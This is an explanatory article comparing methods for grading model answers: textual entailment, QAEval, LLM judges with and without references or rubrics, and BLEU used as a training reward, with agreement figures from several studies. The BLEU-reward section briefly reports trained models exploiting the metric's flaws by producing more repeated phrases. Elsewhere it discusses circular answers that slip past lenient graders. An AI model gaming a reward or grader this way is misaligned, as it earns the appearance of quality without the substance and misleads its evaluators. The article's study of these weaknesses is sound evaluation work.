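One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, Yao and Barbosa (2024) use this relation to compare answers without training a new model. They have GPT-3.5 combine the question with each answer into a full statement, then ask it whether each statement entails the other.

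In their example, the question is where the body best absorbs iron. The reference is "in the duodenum", and the answer is "in the small intestine". The duodenum is part of the small intestine, so the reference entails the answer, but the answer doesn't entail the reference. The method therefore classifies the answer as less informative than the reference, although a human rater had accepted it as correct.

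The table shows the results a model should give on the same tests if it makes no mistakes. The reference is "osmosis is the movement of water across a membrane".

| Answer | Entails the reference | Entailed by the reference | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Osmosis is the process of osmosis" | no | yes | less informative |
| "Osmosis is the movement of water" | no | yes | less informative |
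| "Osmosis is water passing through a membrane" | yes | yes | equivalent |
| "Osmosis is the movement of water across a membrane, powered by sunlight" | yes | no | more informative |
| "Osmosis is the movement of salt across a membrane" | no | no | wrong |
| "Osmosis is not the movement of water across a membrane" | no | no | wrong |

The circular answer passes if the program checks only whether the reference entails it, because an empty statement follows from anything. The program can catch it by checking whether the answer entails the reference, since "the process of osmosis" does not imply that water crosses a membrane.

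Yao and Barbosa's standard rule would still accept the circular answer. The rule counts less informative answers as correct because the human raters in their data accepted answers at any level of detail. The table below shows the percentage of answers to questions from Natural Questions on which each method agreed with those raters. The last entailment row uses the stricter rule, which rejects less informative answers.

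| Method | ChatGPT's answers | GPT-4's answers | BingChat's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| Exact wording | 80.3 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-3.5, asked directly | 82.2 | 80.9 | 69.5 |
| Entailment, smaller models | 83.2 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| Entailment, GPT-3.5 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 88.1 |
| Entailment, GPT-3.5, stricter rule | 88.0 | 90.1 | 87.6 |
| Another person | 95.6 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

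These are mostly factual questions with short answers, and the stricter rule lowers the result by less than one percentage point, so it seems to reject circular answers with little loss. For definitions, though, the rule would also reject "the movement of water", which is incomplete but informative.

To give partial marks, Yao and Barbosa had GPT-3.5 explain how to get from the reference to a less informative answer. The answer loses marks for each step, or according to how difficult GPT-3.5 rates the reasoning. These marks separated answers that people accepted from those they rejected with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for word overlap. But this method would probably give circular answers too many marks. "Osmosis is the process of osmosis" takes almost no reasoning to derive, so it could get a higher partial mark than an informative but incomplete answer.

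Extra detail causes the opposite problem. The answer about sunlight is false, but it entails the reference because it contains all of it. The method ranks this answer above an exact match because it checks answers only against the reference, not the facts.

In principle, entailment handles negation much better than BERTScore, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. But negation also reverses the direction of entailment between specific and general terms. "Iron is absorbed in the duodenum" entails "iron is absorbed in the small intestine", but "iron is not absorbed in the small intestine" entails "iron is not absorbed in the duodenum". A model that has learned only that specific terms imply general ones will get the second case backwards. The agreement figures above don't separate negated answers from others, so they don't show how often this happens.

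Entailment judgments are also sometimes wrong. Yao and Barbosa cite accuracies of 86% and 89% for GPT-3.5 on two standard entailment datasets, though newer models would probably do better. In a separate test, a Llama-2 model trained on half the data agreed with the raters 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.2% for entailment. A trained checker may therefore be better when labelled answers are available, but entailment gives a clearer reason for rejecting an answer.

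### Turning the reference into questions

If a candidate contains the same information as the reference, it should answer the same questions. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, built a metric for summaries on this idea, called QAEval. It has four steps:

1. Pick out the noun phrases in the reference. These are the expected answers.
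2. Generate a question for each one, using a language model trained on 55,000 questions written by people.
3. Have another model look for the answer in the candidate. It can also decide that the candidate contains no answer. Its training data, SQuAD 2.0, include unanswerable questions.
4. Compare each answer with the expected one, by exact match or word overlap, and average the results.

Suppose the reference is "Several churches in Baghdad have been attacked" and the candidate is "Churches in the Iraqi capital have been attacked". For the question "What has been attacked in Baghdad?", the expected answer is "several churches", and the candidate's answer, "churches", scores 0.67 for word overlap. For the question "Where have several churches been attacked?", the expected answer is "Baghdad", and the candidate's answer, "the Iraqi capital", scores 0. The average is 0.33, although the two sentences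 mean nearly the same thing.

Deutsch and colleagues compared QAEval with human ratings of summaries from the 2008 competition and of newer summaries of news articles. The table gives Pearson correlations for whole systems and for individual summaries. The Pyramid Score was available only for 2008.

| Metric | Systems, 2008 | Summaries, 2008 | Systems, news | Summaries, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
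| QAEval, word overlap | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| MoverScore | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Pyramid Score | 0.90 | 0.59 | – | – |

QAEval was very good at comparing systems but no better than the other metrics at comparing individual summaries from 2008. Deutsch and colleagues attribute this to the number of questions behind each score. A summary's score depends on about 110 questions, while a system's depends on more than 5,000, so random errors largely cancel out in the system's score.

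The errors came mostly from the last two steps. On the 2008 summaries, the F1 score for recognising whether a question had an answer was 52.4, compared with 92.0 on SQuAD 2.0. When the model correctly recognised that a question had an answer, a person judged 84.3% of its answers correct, but their average word-overlap score was only 47.2%. In one case, the expected answer was "The February assassination" and the model found a phrase about the killing of Rafiq Hariri. Both referred to the same event but shared almost no words.

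On a small sample, having a person answer the questions and check the answers raised the correlation for individual summaries from 0.31 to 0.58. Questions written by an expert gave no better results than generated ones, and slightly worse results for whole systems.

Questions about noun phrases also miss some information. From "A Turkish novelist was arrested", QAEval generates a question about who was arrested but not about the novelist's nationality. This matters for definitions, where an adjective can be the distinguishing feature.

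Asking questions remains a promising way to assess long answers. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on automatic metrics, including ProxyQA, a newer question-based method that followed majority human preferences better than standard metrics did. It also cites a study in which no existing automatic metric predicted which long answers people preferred.

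QAEval works poorly on short definitions because they produce so few questions. "Osmosis is the movement of water across a membrane" produces four, one for each noun phrase ("osmosis", "the movement", "water" and "a membrane"). The empty answer "osmosis is the osmosis of osmosis" contains only one of these phrases, so it can get at most one question right and score 0.25. Ideally it would score 0, but the model might still answer "osmosis" when asked what moves water across a membrane.

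The correct answer "water passing through a thin barrier" might also score only 0.25. "Water" matches an expected answer, but "a thin barrier" shares no content word with "a membrane". The false definition about salt could get three questions right and score 0.75. These scores are inferences from how QAEval works, as the study didn't test definitions. An answer-equivalence model in the final step could give credit for "a thin barrier", but the false definition would still get only the question about water wrong.

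## Large language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can grade answers by following written instructions, without training on graded examples. The instructions can include requirements that BERTScore cannot check, such as a rule that a definition must explain a term without relying on that term. How well the instructions are applied depends on the model and on the material provided with the answer.

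### Three set-ups

A program inserts the question and the answer into a prompt that describes the task and lists the possible verdicts. The language model acting as the judge then writes a reply, often discussing the answer before giving a verdict in a fixed format, and the program extracts the verdict. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric*, judges' ratings agree better with people's when the prompt includes an instruction to give reasons.

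| Set-up | What the judge receives | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | question and answer | whether the answer is right, going by its own knowledge |
| Answer matching | question, answer and reference | whether the answer conveys what the reference says |
| Rubric | question, answer and a list of criteria, sometimes with a reference | how far the answer meets each criterion |

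*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared answer matching with judging without a reference. In its matching prompt, the judge is told to accept an answer that contains at least as much information as the reference, in any wording, so a circular definition should fail if the reference is informative. The prompt also allows extra detail and tells the judge not to assess whether the answer is correct. A judge that follows it literally would accept "osmosis is the movement of water across a membrane, powered by sunlight".

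They first used mathematics problems, for which a program can work out the true grades. To compare these with the judges' verdicts, they used Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and P<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they accept answers. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the true grades 70% of the time, but its π is about −0.18.

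DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, had a π of 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A version of Qwen3 with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference. A judge that has a reference only needs to recognise the same result in another form, while a judge without one more or less has to solve the problem itself.

Chandak and colleagues then hand-graded answers to questions from two broad knowledge tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They kept only the questions that both graders considered specific enough to have a single correct answer, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these questions, recent models used as matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other. Models that judged answers without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the errors DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini made in this role came from accepting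 wrong answers. Like the matchers, the human graders compared each answer with the reference, which gives matching some advantage in this test.

### A rubric for a definition

Some rubrics use the same general criteria for every question. In *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025), judges score answers to scientific questions from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including relevance, correctness, completeness, informativeness and conciseness. A circular definition is relevant and concise and contains nothing false. If it got 1 for completeness and informativeness and 5 for the other seven criteria, its average would still be 4.1.

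A rubric for one particular question can name the information that a good answer must contain. For "What is a barometer?", it could be:

- 1 point if the answer identifies a barometer as an instrument or device.
- 2 points if it states, in any words, that a barometer measures air pressure.
- No points for a statement that explains the term only by means of "barometer" or "barometric".
- 0 points in total if it makes a false claim about what a barometer measures or how it works.
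- The pass mark is 3 points.

The table shows the marks that the four answers from the earlier barometer example should get.

| Answer | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "A barometer is an instrument that takes barometer readings" | 1 | fail |
| "A barometer is an instrument that measures air temperature" | 0 | fail |
| "A device that shows how heavily the atmosphere presses down" | 3 | pass |
| "A barometer is an instrument that measures air pressure, usually with a column of mercury or a sealed metal capsule" | 3 | pass |

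The third answer passes, although BERTScore would probably rank it last. The circular answer earns a third of the points for "instrument", and without a pass mark, an average over many questions would include that partial credit.

Someone has to write such a rubric for every question and decide which information is essential. The KPQA model, which learned to weight the important words in an answer, often misidentified those words in descriptions. A person can decide what is essential once per question and check that decision before grading starts.

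### Agreement with human graders

*Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026) tested BERTScore and LLM judges on the same answers. Five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 50 statistics questions, and several people graded each answer for correctness (40% of the total), explanation (35%) and reasoning (25%). Three of the models then judged the answers using the question, a correct solution and the same rubric. The table gives Kendall correlations with the average human scores.

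| Metric | Correctness | Explanation | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.047 | −0.006 | 0.022 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| BLEU | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek as judge | 0.275 | 0.209 | 0.298 |
| Mistral as judge | 0.461 | 0.456 | 0.482 |
| LLaMA as judge | 0.474 | 0.521 | 0.536 |

BERTScore's ranking of the answers was almost unrelated to the human ranking. The LLM judges did much better, as LLM judges also did on medical conclusions, Greek exams and Japanese definitions. However, these judges were small, and some of the answers they graded were their own. DeepSeek wrote the best solutions but was the worst judge. On one LLaMA model's answers, BERTScore's correlation with correctness was 0.338 and the DeepSeek judge's was −0.050, so a judge can do worse than BERTScore on some answers even when it has the reference and a rubric.

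Other studies measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 items, each graded by three people. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a judge to compare GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official ones. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two researchers and a GPT-4o judge graded 235 answers, and the judge was given both the correct answer and a known incorrect one. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade an assistant that answers students' questions about policies. GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 0 to 2 for correctness and for groundedness, which is how well the source text supports the answer.

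| Study | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *Judge's Verdict*, GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | 0.92 | 0.81 and 0.73 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 0.88 | 0.74 (calculated from its published counts) |
| *Unjamming Deferrals*, groundedness | – | 0.40 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals*, correctness | – | 0.14 |

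When the judge had a correct answer to compare with, its agreement with people was fairly close to the agreement between people. *Judge's Verdict* classes half of the 54 judges it tested as human-like or better, so this level of agreement doesn't require one particular model.

In *Unjamming Deferrals*, the judge's average grade for groundedness was 1.67 and the human average was 1.63, yet kappa was only 0.40. Two graders can produce nearly the same average while disagreeing about many individual answers.

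Results vary just as much in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that correlated judges' scores with those of experts, and the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) fell below this range, with correlations of 0.275 and 0.340, but correlated with each other at 0.531. Judges can share the same errors, so agreement between them, such as the high agreement in RECOM, is weak evidence that their scores are correct.

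Grading is harder when the judge has to recognise incomplete answers. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), people and judges sorted 330 answers into correct, incomplete and incorrect. When the scoring treated "correct" and "incomplete" as equivalent, all the judges agreed with people on 82% to 84% of answers. When the scoring separated the two, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with people on 50.0% of answers without seeing the question and 54.2% when shown it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 68.7% when shown the question. Grading an uninformative definition depends on the same distinction, since such a definition usually has the right subject but lacks the content.

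### Lenient and strict judges

Judges can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and a single agreement figure doesn't show which is more common. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured both kinds of error. They took 998 answers to factual questions. Two people checked the facts for 400 of them without seeing the references, and agreed with a kappa of 0.74.

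Each grader in the table gives a score from 0 to 1. The lenient error is the average score of the wrong answers, and the strict error is 1 minus the average score of the correct answers. The AUC measures how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. All the LLM judges used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.584 |
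| Word overlap (F1) | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.806 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.854 |
| Judge with references, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.894 |
| Judge with references, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.930 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.985 |

BEM, the small answer-equivalence model that did well on its own test data, was far too lenient here. The judges that were given references were too strict. In an earlier set of 624 answers, Feng and colleagues found that a yes-or-no judge had rejected 66 correct answers and accepted only 5 wrong ones. The main cause was incomplete or outdated references.

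The legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* show the same pattern. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted 3% of those they considered incorrect. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but not specific enough for the judge.

Feng and colleagues' method, FactForm, gives the judge a second source of facts. A language model writes search queries from the question alone, then summarises the retrieved Wikipedia passages in a short note. The judge first compares the answer with the references and uses the note only if they don't match. It records its decisions in a fixed form, and a program converts them into a score. The method halved the strict error of the five-point judge and barely changed its lenient error.

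Circular definitions might still score too high on the form. An answer with no substantive content gets 0, but one that is only less specific than the reference gets 0.85 if the note doesn't settle the matter. A judge could put "osmosis is the process of osmosis" in either category. Feng and colleagues tested factual questions with short answers, so their results don't show how a judge would score it.

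Leniency is more common when the judge has no reference or is a small model. One of the small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* gave scores that differed from human scores by an average of 27.7 points and were 23.0 points too high overall. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave 1.24. Even with a correct solution to compare against, the DeepSeek judge in the statistics study gave 3.5 out of 5 for correctness to a solution that put a gambler's chance of winning at about 0.05 instead of 0.25.

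D'Souza and colleagues tested leniency by removing sentences from answers, shuffling them, or adding redundant text or unrelated sports news. Llama-3.1-8B still gave answers containing sports news an average of more than 4 out of 5 for correctness. After further training on normal and damaged answers, it gave scores of around 1 for severe damage and 3 for slight damage. But it had been rewarded for giving these scores during training, and the researchers did not compare them with human grades. Training on this kind of damage may also not help the model recognise other faults, such as an empty definition.

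### Conflicts with the judge's own knowledge

An LLM judge can mark an answer wrong even when it matches the reference exactly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing reference answers with incorrect ones and telling 13 judges to grade by the reference they were given. Each judge saw one answer that agreed with the original reference and another that agreed with the replacement, so a judge that accepted or rejected every answer would have an accuracy of 50%.

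The table gives the accuracy on science questions when the replacement was an answer of the same type taken from another question.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Most of the additional errors were cases where the judge rejected an answer that agreed with the replacement reference. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer to the question. Larger models were not consistently better, and more detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

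A judge that ignores references it considers false may reject correct answers, because references often define a term in a special way. Suppose a contract defines "business day" to include Saturdays. A judge might reject an answer that correctly gives this definition because business days normally exclude weekends. Lee and colleagues replaced names and other short answers, so the effect on definitions could be smaller.

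Results can also change greatly between two versions of a model. GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed by less than one point with the original references but by more than 45 points with the replaced ones. A developer who switches judges therefore can't assume that old and new scores are comparable, even if both judges did well on ordinary questions.

### Length, position and style

*The illusion of a perfect metric* lists a preference for long answers among the known biases of LLM judges, and warns that fluent but inaccurate answers may score too high. The preference for long answers is consistent with the higher relevance ratings that RECOM's judges gave to models with longer answers. Its effect is hard to measure without human ratings, because a longer answer may really be more relevant.

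When a judge compares two answers in one prompt, their order can affect its choice. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoids this by having the judge score each answer in a separate prompt. It also cites research in which judges favoured text they had written, possibly because it was more familiar to them. Neither Chandak and colleagues nor D'Souza and colleagues found signs of this preference in their data. It probably has less effect when a judge matches an answer to a reference than when it chooses the better of two essays.

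*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found no bias in its judge towards answers worded like the reference. Such a bias would bring back one of BERTScore's main problems. On 45 solutions that people had also graded, the judge gave less credit for overlap with the reference than the human graders did.

### The case for similarity scores

The same 45 legal solutions provide some of the best recent evidence for counting shared words. The human grades correlated at 0.70 with BLEU, 0.68 with ROUGE and 0.72 with METEOR, but only at 0.32 with sentence-embedding similarity. Overlap probably worked so well because a good legal solution has to name the right provisions and use the right technical terms. Longer solutions tended to do better, but the correlations remained after a correction for length. In the statistics study, however, BLEU's correlation with the human grades was close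 to zero, so anyone who wants to use overlap has to check it on their own task.

Similarity scores cost little to compute and are repeatable. With the same software, model and settings, BERTScore gives the same result next year as today. An LLM judge's scores can vary between runs, although the difference is often small. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, two runs of the same judge differed by an average of 0.016 to 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove a judge's consistent errors. A developer can also prevent unannounced changes to the judge by using a model with downloadable weights.

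Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching added little to the cost of generating the answers, so the cost of judging is a small concern for ordinary tests. It matters more during training, when a program may have to score a huge number of answers.

#### Overlap as a reward in training

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program gives each one a score called a reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a separate language model trained on human preferences. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether BLEU could replace the reward model.

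The comparison began with 889 prompts for which a user had chosen the better of two answers. BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2% of the time when it had five references written by other language models, while two reward models matched it 76.7% and 77.6% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched it 65.1% of the time. With a single reference, BERTScore and ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU.

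BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. It was over 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but 60.9% with one from a half-billion-parameter model, which is worse than choosing the longer answer. Agreement also fell when the references were much longer than the answers, and BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

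Chang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 prompts. The table gives its average score on four instruction-following tests, graded by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.3 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 |
| Imitating the references, as many steps as with BLEU | 45.8 |
| Reward model | 45.9 |

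BLEU worked nearly as well as the reward model and was up to 48 times faster to compute. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts and five references per prompt, BERTScore and BLEU both led to an average of 44.2. Imitating the references for longer worked just as well, so much of the benefit may come from having good references.

The judge's scores alone would be weak evidence, but two people also compared 120 pairs of answers. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other model's in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. On two of three sets of factual questions, the BLEU-trained model also produced more accurate text than the models trained in other ways.

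A metric that is poor at grading single answers can evidently still be useful as a reward. It only has to rank answers by the same model to the same prompt slightly better than chance, because many small corrections add up over thousands of examples. But training can also exploit a metric's flaws. All three models that Chang and colleagues trained produced more repeated phrases when trained with BLEU than with the reward model. The share was 15.5% with BLEU and 13.2% with the reward model for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.9% and 16.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. They did not publish this figure for the model trained with BERTScore, and none of the experiments checked for circular definitions.

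### Using a judge for short answers

A language model that judges answers without a reference answer must be able to answer the questions correctly itself. One way to check this is to have it answer the test questions first and compare its answers with trusted ones. If it does badly, its judgments of other models' answers are unlikely to be reliable. Even a model that answers well needs an explicit instruction to reject vague or circular answers, because the most common error in judging is being too lenient.

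Answer matching requires complete, current references and questions whose correct answers differ only in wording. A judge with references rejects correct answers more often than it accepts wrong ones, so human review is most useful for the answers it rejects. Answers marked "cannot judge" also need attention. In the data Feng and colleagues examined, 79% to 89% of these answers were correct, so leaving them out or counting them as wrong would distort the results. For definitions, the prompt should also ask whether the answer adds false claims, which ordinary matching does not catch.

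Before using a rubric, its author can test it on answers of known quality, including a circular one and one that gives the wrong distinguishing feature. Two people should also use it to grade some answers independently. If they can't agree on whether an answer contains a required point, a model's verdict on that point means little.

Known error rates can improve an estimate of how many answers are correct. If a judge accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, and accepts a share a of all answers, the estimated share of correct answers is

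$$\frac{a - f}{t - f}$$

The legal judge accepts 85% of correct answers (t = 0.85) and 3.2% of incorrect ones (f = 0.032). If it accepted 70% of another system's answers, the estimated share of correct answers would be about 82%. This estimate is valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers, and it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

An ordinary sample of graded answers may contain very few circular ones. If the sample has 10 and the judge rejects them all, it could still accept as many as 26% of circular answers in general (the upper limit with 95% confidence). If it rejects 100 out of 100, the limit is about 3%. It is therefore worth writing a hundred circular answers to test the judge, and running them again whenever the judge or its prompt changes.
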